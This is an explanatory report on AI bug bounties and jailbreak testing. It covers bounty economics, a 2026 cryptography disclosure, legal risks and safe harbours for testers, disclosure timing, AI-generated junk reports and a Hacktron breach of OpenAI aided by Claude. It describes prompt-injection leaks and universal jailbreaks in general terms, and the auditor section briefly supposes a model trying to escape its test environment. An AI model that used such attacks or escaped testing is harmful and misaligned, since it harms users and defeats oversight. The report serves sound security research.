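But a single report can sometimes help the company block many jailbreaks. If it learns from one example how to stop 600 of the 1,000, the attacker needs two and a half times as many attempts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think some defences can do this, and whether a jailbreak bounty makes anyone safer depends largely on whether they are right. If the company only adds each winning prompt to a list of forbidden prompts, the bounty mostly makes its system look safer without making it much harder to jailbreak.

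Jailbreaks that work on more than one model increase both the benefit and the risk of finding flaws. A criminal working on one company's chatbot may find an attack that also works on another's, which raises p for everyone. If a researcher publishes after only one company has fixed the flaw, users of the other models are exposed, which raises q. Telling all the affected companies before publishing keeps the benefit and avoids most of the risk. Anthropic's secrecy rules for its jailbreak bounty keep q low, but p stays high for other companies' users unless Anthropic passes the reports on to those companies.

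### Whether testing has hardened the models

In Gray Swan's first Arena contest, in 2024, even OpenAI's and Anthropic's models usually withstood attacks for only about a day. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that AI companies have since made their models substantially more robust. He thought OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had held out longer than the Chinese open models because the two companies had spent more money and attention on safeguards.

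This is encouraging, especially the comparison between companies, because the same contestants attacked both groups of models in the same period with the same tools. It suggests that work on safeguards helps, but it is weaker evidence that testing does. A company that spends heavily on safeguards also hires better researchers, collects more data and trains larger models, and any of these could explain the improvement. Fredrikson gave no success rates for the newer models, and his company sells testing to the developers whose models he praised.

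If Fredrikson is right that fewer people can now do this work, models may look stronger partly because the lawyer from Melbourne and others like him have stopped testing them. The products have changed too, and a chatbot that resists a rude request is not necessarily safe once it can read web pages and spend money. AI companies may have mostly solved the 2024 problem of chatbots giving in to such requests, but created a harder one by giving chatbots these new abilities.

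Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks offer somewhat better evidence, because they tested one defence against one kind of attack. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on one early round, far longer than a day, and Anthropic later reported one universal jailbreak from its bounty testing. But the comparison with the early Arena contestants isn't quite fair, because they needed only one bad answer rather than ten.

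Three thousand hours is also only about four weeks of full-time work for twenty people. The result suggests that Anthropic's classifiers would stop a bored teenager or a lone criminal, but a government or a well-funded terrorist group could afford to keep trying.

Testing strengthens a model only if somebody finds a weakness and the company uses what it learns. If a hundred people attack a classifier and fail, the classifier is no stronger than before. The company has still learned that it can rely on the classifier a little more, which is worth paying for, and customers benefit if the company would otherwise have released a worse one.

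A company could test whether bounty reports make a classifier harder to break by training one version with the reports and one without, then giving both to new testers who don't know which is which. If the version trained with the reports takes 40 hours to break and the other takes 10, the reports made a real difference. The testers must not have taken part in the bounty, since otherwise the experiment would show only that the company had blocked their favourite tricks. The experiment would be affordable because a classifier is much smaller than a chatbot.

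### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the methods have been in use, and programmers cannot patch them. Users have to move to the newer US standards for *post-quantum cryptography* (methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers), which the weaknesses do not affect.

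The two companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The National Security Agency (NSA) both protects American government communications and spies on foreign ones. On December 2, it urged operators of the most sensitive US systems to speed up the change, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Officials saw no immediate threat, but Otto reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) notes that British officials confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat.

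When a flaw could do enormous harm, the cost of finding it hardly matters. If the harm would be $100 billion and the search costs $10 million, the work pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that harm by more than a hundredth of a percentage point. Whether it does depends almost entirely on whether an attacker would have found the flaw anyway and how much disclosing it helps him.

The companies' account suggests that p is high. Two groups working separately found weaknesses in recent months, as soon as their models were good enough. The companies don't say that both groups found the same weakness, so this may not strictly be rediscovery. But if two laboratories found something, a third with a similar model probably would too. The companies add that American laboratories "are not the only research labs".

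They have tried to keep q low by saying very little. Hiding the dates makes sense, since a rival who knew when the discovery happened could guess how capable a model has to be to make it. But attackers now know that there is something to find. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of cryptography, is affected. This advice, which Tsai quotes, helps defenders decide what to replace first, but it also helps attackers decide where to look.

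Anthropic was much more open when the risk was lower. In July, it published AI-discovered attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so criminals had little to exploit. In November, it published findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of post-quantum cryptography. Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the quantum attack it described would need computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems now in use. The companies say the December weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice work.

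Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, supports telling governments and affected organisations before the public, but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or "a handful of AI laboratories", so pausing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the subject, though perhaps not in which side is right.

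Her argument is strong if rivals can reach the same results on their own. It is weaker if they depend on American laboratories for models, methods or people, because leaked research could speed them up. The companies seem to take this risk seriously, since they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. But a pause would also leave defenders ignorant, and they need years of warning. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the change to their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

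An early warning helps more with this flaw than with most. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. Petra's email company can stop its leak with one repair, but nobody can re-encrypt a message that a foreign government copied last year. A hospital that switches in 2027 instead of 2030 protects three more years of patients' records.

Telling the government first is harder to judge. Herr and colleagues describe an official process by which American agencies decide whether to report a software flaw to its maker or keep it for their own use. If others are unlikely to rediscover the flaw, the agencies have more reason to keep it. The NSA could in principle use these weaknesses against people who are slow to switch. It has publicly urged people to switch, which is somewhat reassuring because it reduces the NSA's own opportunities to exploit them.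 But its advice was mainly for American security systems, and a small company in Peru may never read it.

The people who found the weakness were also salaried staff with models that no bounty researcher could use. The case supports testing, but it doesn't show that outsiders like Petra are necessary. Both companies are now adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards should slow criminals, but they could also make it harder for an independent cryptographer to check the next set of standards for a similar weakness.

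## Who may test, and who may publish

A cryptographer can attack a published cipher on her own computer without asking anyone. A researcher testing a commercial chatbot normally has to use the company's servers, through an account the company can close. So the company has a good deal of control over who tests its products, and several laws add to that control.

### The risks to an uninvited tester

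If the company behind the email assistant had no bounty or disclosure programme and Petra tested it anyway, her main criminal risk in the United States would come from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids access to a computer without authorisation and also lets companies sue. It helps her a lot that she used only her own accounts. But it is unclear whether a hidden instruction that gets an AI system to release data counts as unauthorised access, and few people want to risk a court case to find out.

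In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under this law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. This is only a policy for federal prosecutors, so a later administration could withdraw it, and it doesn't stop state prosecutors or private lawsuits. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Biased career advice, for example, isn't a security flaw, so testing for it may not count as security research. But someone who compares a chatbot's answers from an ordinary account probably isn't breaking into anything, so a prosecution seems unlikely.

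Copyright law can also apply. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. A researcher who cracks an app's encryption to read the hidden instructions it sends to a model might break this law even if they copy nothing for sale.

Most testers are much more likely to face an account ban than a court case, since a company can ban them immediately and without a judge. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited research into safety and trustworthiness. Longpre said in the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* that researchers outside elite circles fear losing their accounts, as has happened at many companies, and hurting their chances of getting a job there.

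A company can reduce some of these risks with a safe harbour, but not all of them.

| Risk | Who can act | What a company's safe harbour can do |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge for computer misuse | Prosecutors | Give the researcher evidence that the company authorised the test |
| Lawsuit for computer misuse or bypassing a lock | The company, or another firm whose system the test reached | Rule out a suit by the company that made the promise |
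| Account ban | The company | Prevent it, if the promise covers accounts |
| Claim for breaking a secrecy agreement | The company that required the agreement | Usually nothing |

### What counts as good faith

HackerOne's definition of good-faith research closely follows the Justice Department's. The researcher must access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results "primarily" to make that kind of product or its users safer.

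Petra can meet the definition even though she wanted the money. The word "solely" applies to what she was doing on the computer and her immediate purpose, which was to test it, not to why she wanted to test it. If wanting a reward were bad faith, nobody could take part in a bounty in good faith.

Purpose still matters when two people behave identically. Suppose Petra and a thief each find a way into a customer database and immediately stop, Petra because she plans to write a report and the thief because he plans to look for a buyer. Only Petra is acting in good faith, but nobody can prove it until one of them takes a further step.

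HackerOne's definition excludes research for the purpose of extortion. Petra is making a threat if she writes, "Pay me $5,000 or I'll publish this on Friday," but she is giving notice if she writes, "I plan to publish this in 90 days, whether or not you pay," because paying her wouldn't stop publication. OpenAI requires people who report security incidents to share the information "unconditionally", which presumably rules out the first email. It might also rule out the second if OpenAI treated a publication date as a condition.

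Companies can adjust the definition in their own favour. IBM (2025) uses nearly the same words as HackerOne, but adds IBM to the list of parties the researcher must avoid harming. That is reasonable if the harm is a crashed server, but it would be worrying if a truthful article that embarrassed IBM also counted.

HackerOne thinks a company shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. It wants the two sides to try to agree and, if they can't, to look to best practice. This is fair in principle, but HackerOne doesn't provide anyone to settle the dispute, and the company can usually afford better lawyers.

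### When a bounty looks like a ransom

In late 2016 two hackers told Uber that they had found a serious flaw and demanded a six-figure payment. They had already downloaded data on 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme, which normally paid at most $10,000, and had them sign secrecy agreements that falsely stated the hackers had taken no data. Uber didn't disclose the breach to the public for about a year.

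The hackers later pleaded guilty. In 2022 a jury also convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation into the company's security and of concealing a crime. Calling the payment a bounty suited both sides, because it made the hackers look like researchers and the breach look like a test. Under HackerOne's definition, the hackers were clearly not researchers, because they copied far more data than they needed to prove the flaw and then demanded money.

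A 2024 dispute between the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken and the security firm CertiK is harder to judge. CertiK's staff found a flaw that let them credit accounts with money nobody had deposited. Kraken said that $4 was enough to prove the flaw, yet the researchers withdrew nearly $3 million and wouldn't return it until Kraken estimated how much damage the flaw could have done. Kraken called this extortion. CertiK did return the money, and said it had always meant to. It also said that it had been testing whether large withdrawals would set off Kraken's alarms, and that Kraken had threatened its employees.

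CertiK may well be telling the truth about its motives, but a company can't run a bounty on the assumption that anyone who takes $3 million will give it back. A company can enforce a rule about conduct, such as requiring testers to stop once they have proven a flaw, without judging their motives. CertiK could easily have followed such a rule and asked Kraken for permission to test the alarms.

### Safe harbours for AI research

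In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour. ARVA, a nonprofit that works on AI flaws and supported the letter, lists basic protection and fairer access to models among its demands. In an accompanying paper, Longpre, Klyman and others proposed that companies make a legal promise not to sue researchers who follow accepted disclosure rules, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for the same work. Researchers need both, because protection from lawsuits doesn't let them keep testing if their accounts are suspended.

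The paper reviewed seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection, according to the summary in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). Companies have a reasonable worry about the technical promise, because an automatic system can't distinguish a researcher asking for bomb instructions from someone who wants to build a bomb. If every suspended user could claim to be a researcher, the company would have to investigate thousands of claims. It could register researchers in advance, but then it would be choosing its own critics unless a university or another outside body handled the registration.

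Several companies told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until the government required them to. The researchers therefore asked Congress to write a safe harbour into law.

Supporters also sought an exemption under copyright law. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), petitioners must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a particular class of works over the next three years. An exemption for security research already existed, and petitioners wanted a similar one for research into the trustworthiness of AI. The Justice Department's computer crime section, Senator Mark Warner and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration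 supported the proposal.

Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing the proposed exemption for AI security research. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that she found the researchers' problems came from other companies' control of online platforms, not from section 1201, and suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) confirms that the Librarian of Congress followed her recommendations in full. Suzy Wilson, an official at the Copyright Office, stressed that the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

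Perlmutter's reasoning is fairly convincing, because a right to bypass copyright locks won't reopen Petra's account if a company closes it. Klyman and colleagues had also acknowledged that researchers could still face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But a researcher who needs to break a lock to study bias remains at risk, and the next exemptions aren't due until October 2027.

The law offered no help, so HackerOne (2026) wrote its own terms, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, and launched them in January. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action, to make limited exceptions to its terms of service, and to support researchers if somebody else makes a claim against them. The terms cover unintended outputs and ways around safety features as well as security flaws. They don't change a programme's scope, so a company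 can promise not to sue Petra over a jailbreak without paying her for it.

HackerOne recommends that protection for researchers apply from the start of the research, not from the date of the report, and that companies be unable to withdraw it afterwards. But companies have to opt in to the AI safe harbour, whereas HackerOne turns on its older one, for ordinary security research, by default in new programmes.

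In its announcement, HackerOne didn't name any company that had adopted the AI safe harbour, and it mentioned Anthropic only as a customer. OpenAI opened its bounty on a rival platform, Bugcrowd. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered CyberScoop's questions about the new terms. Researchers can check whether a HackerOne programme displays the AI safe harbour badge before they start testing.

The promise binds only companies that adopt it, and covers only AI systems they own or control. This is a serious gap for AI products, which often combine several companies' systems. If Petra's email assistant runs on another developer's model, the email company can authorise tests of its own software but not of the model, so the model's developer could still ban or sue her. GitHub's bounty deals with part of this problem. Before GitHub passes even anonymous details of a report to another affected company,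 it tells the researcher and gets that company's commitment not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with the researcher's written permission.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and has no specific defence for good-faith research. Ministers have moved slowly towards adding one. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defence for people who find and share vulnerabilities, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*. In February 2026 an opposition MP, Ben Spencer, proposed requiring a review of whether such a defence was needed, as TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records, but he and others withdrew their proposals after ministers gave assurances. In May the government announced that it would change the law through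 a National Security Bill.

The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing people briefed on the proposals, that the planned defence would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to be British nationals with a professional accreditation that only about 300 people hold, roughly 0.4% of the country's skilled security workers. They would also have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw.

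Petra's work wouldn't qualify even with the accreditation, because sending test emails to an AI assistant isn't scanning. The rule about stopping would be particularly awkward for AI testing, because if she had stopped at the first leak, she couldn't have told the company how often the attack works.

Jen Ellis, who advises the government on security policy, warned that rules based on job titles or certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The Home Office says it is still refining the proposal and must balance research against national security. Officials reportedly fear that criminals would abuse a broad legal defence.

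That fear seems exaggerated if the defence depends on conduct. In July 2026 a court jailed two young men for hacking Transport for London, which cost it about £39 million in damage and lost income. They could hardly have claimed to have tried to avoid harm. Poireault (2026) writes in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* that police used the case to argue for another part of the same reforms, orders that would restrict suspected hackers before a prosecution. These orders aren't due until late 2027 or early 2028, and British researchers would have to wait until then for the defence if it follows the same timetable.

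Most criminal law in the European Union is national. The CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp Launches Report Showing UK Lagging Behind Peer Nations* presents Portugal as a model. Since April 2026, Portuguese law has protected researchers who look for flaws in order to improve security, do no more than necessary and report promptly. They may not seek any financial benefit beyond normal professional pay. The law considers motive more closely than HackerOne's definition does, and an amateur hoping for a bounty may need legal advice on whether it counts as normal pay.

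British campaigners also list Germany among the countries with more relaxed laws, but German computer scientists disagree. In *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper from the German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik), Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) call for changes to the law and point out that researchers can face problems with trade secrets and copyright as well as criminal law. In its announcement, *Zeit zu handeln*, the society says it particularly wants better treatment of volunteers.

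The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers instead. From September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give more details within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must also inform affected users. From December 2027, manufacturers will need a policy for coordinated disclosure.

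The duty to report wouldn't cover Petra's leak, because only she has used it, and only in a test. A chatbot that people use only through a website may also fall outside the Act, which mainly covers products such as devices and installed software. The Act doesn't protect researchers from prosecution, but it does limit how long a manufacturer can keep quiet once real attacks have begun.

### The dispute over publication

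Researchers want to publish partly to warn people. Users of the email assistant who know about the leak can turn off automatic replies, and makers of similar products can check for the same weakness. Students and other researchers can learn from the method. Publication also lets outsiders check companies' claims about their products. Klyman and colleagues complain that developers advertise the safety of their models based on internal tests that nobody else can reproduce.

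Companies want time to fix a flaw before it is published, and they have a strong case. Anyone can paste a published jailbreak into a chatbot, while an attack on ordinary software often takes skill to use. Retraining a model can take weeks and create new faults, so a researcher who publishes on the day of discovery puts users at risk for no good reason. If a jailbreak produces instructions for a biological weapon, it seems right never to publish its exact wording.

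Klyman and colleagues are too confident when they reply that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway and that secrecy has long been discredited as a defence. Outsiders were slow to find the flaws in RAND's secret collection, so silence can give a company useful time. But that time helps only if the company uses it to make a repair, and a company with no deadline has less reason to hurry.

The usual compromise in software security is a fixed deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, generally gives makers 90 days before it publishes, and CERT/CC's default is 45. The researchers who got GPT-3.5 to reveal personal information also waited 90 days after telling OpenAI. Anthropic says it fully supports "researchers' right to publicly disclose" flaws and asks only to coordinate the timing, according to terms quoted by CyberScoop. That is a good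 principle, but without a final date, a company can delay publication for a long time.

A deadline works less well for AI because it's often unclear when a flaw has been repaired. One solution is to publish in two stages. After 90 days, Petra could say that hidden text in emails made the assistant leak private messages in 3 of 20 tries, and advise users to check every reply before it goes out. She could keep the wording of her attack to herself until the company had a better defence. Users would get most of the benefit of the warning, and criminals would still have to work out the wording themselves.

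Someone who joins a private programme, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's for biology jailbreaks, may give up the choice of whether to publish. In return, they get permission to run tests that could otherwise get their account closed. If they publish anyway, they could lose the bounty and their place in the programme, and might face a claim for breach of contract. People who strongly want to warn the public are probably the least willing to agree to these terms.

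Some secrecy is reasonable, but Uber's confidentiality agreements helped to hide a crime, and an agreement with no end date can protect a company's reputation long after users stop benefiting from the secrecy. A fairer agreement would let the researcher disclose everything except dangerous details once the flaw is fixed, and would always let the researcher warn other affected companies and the authorities.

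### Outside auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each promised to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of 2026. The White House announced this on December 3, Reuters reports in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the end of the year, the companies will also form internal safety teams and announce a plan for technical controls, including some to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees meet by then to review their compliance.

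An auditor has permission to test, so it doesn't have to worry about prosecution or an account ban. It gets paid whether or not it finds anything. The company may also show it unreleased models and internal records, whereas Petra sees only the finished product. An auditor with good access might therefore discover that a model kept trying to escape from its test environment before release, but Petra could not.

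But the company chooses and pays the auditor, which may hope for another contract next year. Petra can test whatever she likes, including whether the chatbot gives worse career advice to people with foreign names, and she can publish the result if she hasn't signed anything. The auditor may not have been asked to look for bias. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. None of the listed commitments requires them to publish anything.

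In July 2023, leading AI companies voluntarily pledged to the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, Klyman and colleagues judged that few had kept the pledge.

Auditors could still make uninvited testing more useful. They could try to reproduce a sample of the reports that a company rejected and publish how many were valid. They could also check whether the company had banned anyone for sending a report. Petra can't see other people's reports, so she can't tell whether the company ignored hers by mistake or ignores nearly everyone's.

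## What AI-written reports and AI bug-finding change

A company that ignores Petra's report may have too many others to read. Bug bounties began when finding a flaw took skill and writing it up took an evening, so anyone who sent in a report had probably done some honest work. A language model can now find real flaws, but it can also write a convincing report in seconds, whether or not the flaw exists. The people who check reports therefore waste time on fake ones and also have more real ones that they can't ignore.

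### The flood of reports

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the open-source tool curl, ended its bounty in January 2026. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes his explanation that bad reports, many of them AI-written, kept increasing and the project had to "brake the flood in order not to drown".

Stenberg had tried gentler measures. He added a question to the reporting form asking whether the sender had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, and the project still warns that it will "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time. Stenberg blames people more than AI, since they are the ones hoping for an easy payout.

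Sending AI-written reports in bulk can be profitable even when almost all of them are wrong. Suppose someone spends $50 generating and sending 1,000 reports, and one happens to be right and earns $500. The sender makes $450, but if each report takes half an hour to check, the recipients spend 500 hours checking them. Ending the bounty removes the reason to send junk, but it also means that people who do careful work no longer get paid.

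Stenberg knows of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that led to fixes in curl, though he says it isn't possible to work out exactly what share of all the AI-assisted reports were nonsense.

How a company should respond to a surge in reports depends on what share of them is valid. Bugcrowd reported that its queue grew by 334% in three weeks, according to Oyama and colleagues. With the same growth, a company that got 100 reports a week would get 434. If 20 of the original 100 were valid and all the additional ones are junk, the valid share falls from 20% to under 5%, and the company needs a better filter. If the valid share stays at 20%, the company has about 87 real flaws to fix each week instead of 20, and it needs more engineers. Bugcrowd evidently thought junk was a large part of its problem, because in March 2026 it announced permanent bans for people who send low-effort reports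 in bulk.

GitHub explained that new tools, including AI, had lowered the barrier to entry. In May 2026, two months before it split its bounty in two, it began requiring a working demonstration of each flaw and enforcing its scope more strictly. The lower barrier could also have benefits. People who see outside testing as a public service want doctors and lawyers to take part, and AI could help a doctor turn a worrying answer from an AI system into a usable report. But a triager can't tell at a glance whether a fluent report comes from that doctor or from someone who has never used the product.

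### Who bears the cost of the defences

Companies and bounty platforms have tried several defences since 2023. Most of the examples below come from Oyama and colleagues. The platforms Immunefi, Cantina, Code4rena and Sherlock mainly serve cryptocurrency projects.

| Defence | Example | Who bears most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration (*proof of concept*) | GitHub requires one for every flaw | All researchers, including experts |
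| Deposit | Cantina keeps it if a report is spam, and refunds it if an honest report is rejected | People with little money or no ordinary bank account |
| Cap on reports | Immunefi allows newcomers one a day until they earn a reward | Newcomers with several real findings |
| Track record | Node.js, a widely used software project, blocks newcomers without one; Sherlock withholds pay below a minimum record | Newcomers |
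| Identity check | Several large platforms | People who need anonymity or live in excluded countries |
| Permanent ban | Bugcrowd | Spammers, and anyone a triager mistakes for one |

Deposits look like the best of these in theory. With a $50 deposit, somebody who sends 1,000 reports and has 999 rejected as spam loses $49,950. An honest researcher whose reports are mistaken for spam 5% of the time loses an average of $2.50 per report. But $50 is a lot of money in some of the countries where many bounty researchers live, and they have to pay it before they earn anything.

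Requiring a demonstration can also get good reports rejected. The security firm GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, which work like passwords. Triagers wanted proof that the keys could be exploited and closed the reports without paying, but getting that proof would have meant using the keys to break in. Researchers who follow the rule against doing more than necessary may therefore be unable to provide the required proof.

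Flaws in AI systems make this even harder. Petra's attack usually fails, so a triager who tries it only a few times may never see it work. Before AI-written reports became common, the triager might have asked her for more evidence. A triager who has just read forty invented reports may assume hers is invented too and keep her deposit.

### When keeping spammers out helps attackers

Oyama and colleagues ask whether such rules help the companies they are supposed to protect. They start from Gal-Or and colleagues' model, in which researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaw. They add triage costs for the company and *friction* for researchers, meaning the time, money or privacy researchers give up to follow the rules. Attackers don't file reports, so the friction barely affects them.

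Expert researchers join the race until the payoff for one more of them only just covers the friction:

expected payoff from taking part = friction

When a platform adds a rule, the friction rises above the payoff and some experts leave. The remaining experts then have fewer rivals, so their payoff rises until it covers the friction again. The company's costs are:

expected damage from attacks + expected bounties + b × total search effort

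Here b is the *triage burden*. It combines the cost of processing a report with the number of reports that a given amount of searching produces, so it isn't a price in dollars.

The model's base case has ten attackers, a 50% chance that the software contains a severe flaw, a loss of 30 if an attacker finds it first, and a bounty of 20.46. The loss and bounty are in the model's own units. A new rule raises the friction from 0.1285 to 0.1750, and the number of experts falls from about 26 to 9.

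| Triage burden (b) | Company's cost before the rule | Cost after the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.20 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.40 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.60 | 18.65 | 16.48 | −2.17 |
| 0.80 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

The rule hurts the company when b is below about 0.21 and helps it when b is higher. By the paper's figures, if the software contains a severe flaw, attackers find it first about 58% of the time before the rule and 81% after it. Expected damage rises by about 3.6, while expected bounties fall by 2.4 because researchers find the flaw first less often. That leaves the company 1.2 worse off before triage is counted. Each remaining expert searches about 17% harder, but total search effort still falls by 60%, and the triage bill falls with it. At a burden of 0.40, the company saves about 2.2 on triage, more than the 1.2 it loses.

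A platform could easily miss the damage, because each remaining expert's chance of winning a race rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. Average earnings per active researcher would therefore rise even as the company's customers became less safe.

The rule does more harm to companies that have more to lose from an attack. With no triage burden, a company that would lose 10 from a successful attack loses 0.5 from the added friction. A company that would lose 100 loses 11 from the same increase, and the rule drives away all of its experts.

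These figures assume that the company keeps its bounty fixed when the platform changes the rules. In the base case, a company that adjusts its bounty never gains from the added friction, because it can reduce reports by paying less. With b at 0.20, its best response to the rule is to raise the bounty from 17.34 to 19.67. Even then, it keeps only 42% of its experts and its costs rise. It seems doubtful, though, that a company can control the number of AI-written reports through its bounty. The researchers point out that the flood of reports followed the arrival of AI tools, not a change in rewards.

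The model's biggest weakness is that it contains no spam. Every report comes from a genuine expert's search and costs the same to process, so the model leaves out the benefit of stopping junk, which is why platforms introduced the rules. Real rules may therefore work better than they do in the table. The base case also makes attackers very successful, although criminals exploit only a few percent of published flaws. With more realistic figures for attackers, the break-even burden fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, so more companies would benefit from the rules. The base-case bounty is about two thirds of the damage from an attack, which is probably far more generous than most real bounties.

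The general argument holds despite these problems. If a rule burdens honest experts but not attackers, the company has to save enough on triage to make up for the experts it loses. A filter that removes only junk reports would be better than any barrier, but it must rarely reject a real report, because researchers will also leave if they expect triagers to dismiss their work.

A company can partly check this from its own records. It can be confident that a rule helped if it saves more on triage and bounties than:

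loss from one attack × fall in valid severe reports

Suppose valid severe reports fall from ten to eight a year after a new rule, and an attack costs $200,000. The rule certainly helped if it saves the company more than $400,000, the cost of two attacks. If it saves less, it may still have helped, because attackers might never have found the two unreported flaws. Oyama and colleagues estimate that, in the base case, a company would need to observe at least 13 events to detect the fall in reports but at least 112 to detect the rise in successful attacks, so waiting to count attacks would take much longer.

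### How three researchers got into OpenAI

In June 2026 three researchers at Hacktron, a small security startup, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI. *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) identifies them as Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini. They spent less than $3,000 on AI and received a $6,500 bounty. They said the work took "less than 72 hours", according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026).

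The researchers began with OpenAI's user forum, which runs on another organisation's software. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that by June 23 they had an attack that worked on their own copy of the forum but not on OpenAI's. The next day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which quickly found a way past the remaining protection. The researchers then found a mistake in how OpenAI managed employee logins and reached a private store of the company's code through an employee's account. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said it contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets".

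The researchers contacted OpenAI about three hours after they got into the forum, and OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours. The story became public on September 18, 86 days after the report, roughly following the 90-day custom in software security.

The case is strong evidence that AI has made some searches cheap, but it doesn't show that anyone with $3,000 could have done the same, because these were professionals who knew what to look for and had already built most of the attack. OpenAI's forum was also easier to break into than it should have been, because it was missing a fix that the developers of one of its components had made about a year earlier. OpenAI could have used its own powerful models to look for the problem first.

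Their conduct is a little harder to judge. They took over an employee's account to find out how far the problem went, which is more than the minimum that CISA advises companies to allow. But what they learned was useful, and they reported it quickly. OpenAI paid them, so it evidently accepted what they did. A hobbyist who did the same might not get such a friendly response.

The $6,500 bounty seems small for access to a leading AI company's secret code, which makes it a strong example for people who think companies gain most from bounties. Still, a startup probably gains more from the publicity than from the money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that OpenAI began working with Hacktron in November on the security of its connections to outside services. This was a sensible task to choose, since the researchers had got in through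 outside software.

Pogorelec reports that OpenAI also raised its bounty rewards in November. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn more than four times what Hacktron received, though a user forum may not count as a core product. The increase came about six weeks after the story became public, but the two may be unrelated.

### When there are too many real flaws

AI companies now also use their own models to search for flaws. Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, called this approach "continuous defense" when OpenAI announced its security sprint with the firm. It has an advantage over a bounty because the company can repeat the search after every change to its software, without waiting for an outside researcher to have time.

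Open-source projects have less control over when they repair flaws than a company that finds flaws in its own product, because anyone can search their code and a few volunteers may have to deal with everything that is found. Suppose a laboratory's model finds 100 real flaws in a project whose volunteers can repair five a week, so that repairing them all will take 20 weeks. If the laboratory publishes the flaws after 90 days, the volunteers will have repaired about 64, and criminals will be able to read about the other 36 before they are repaired.

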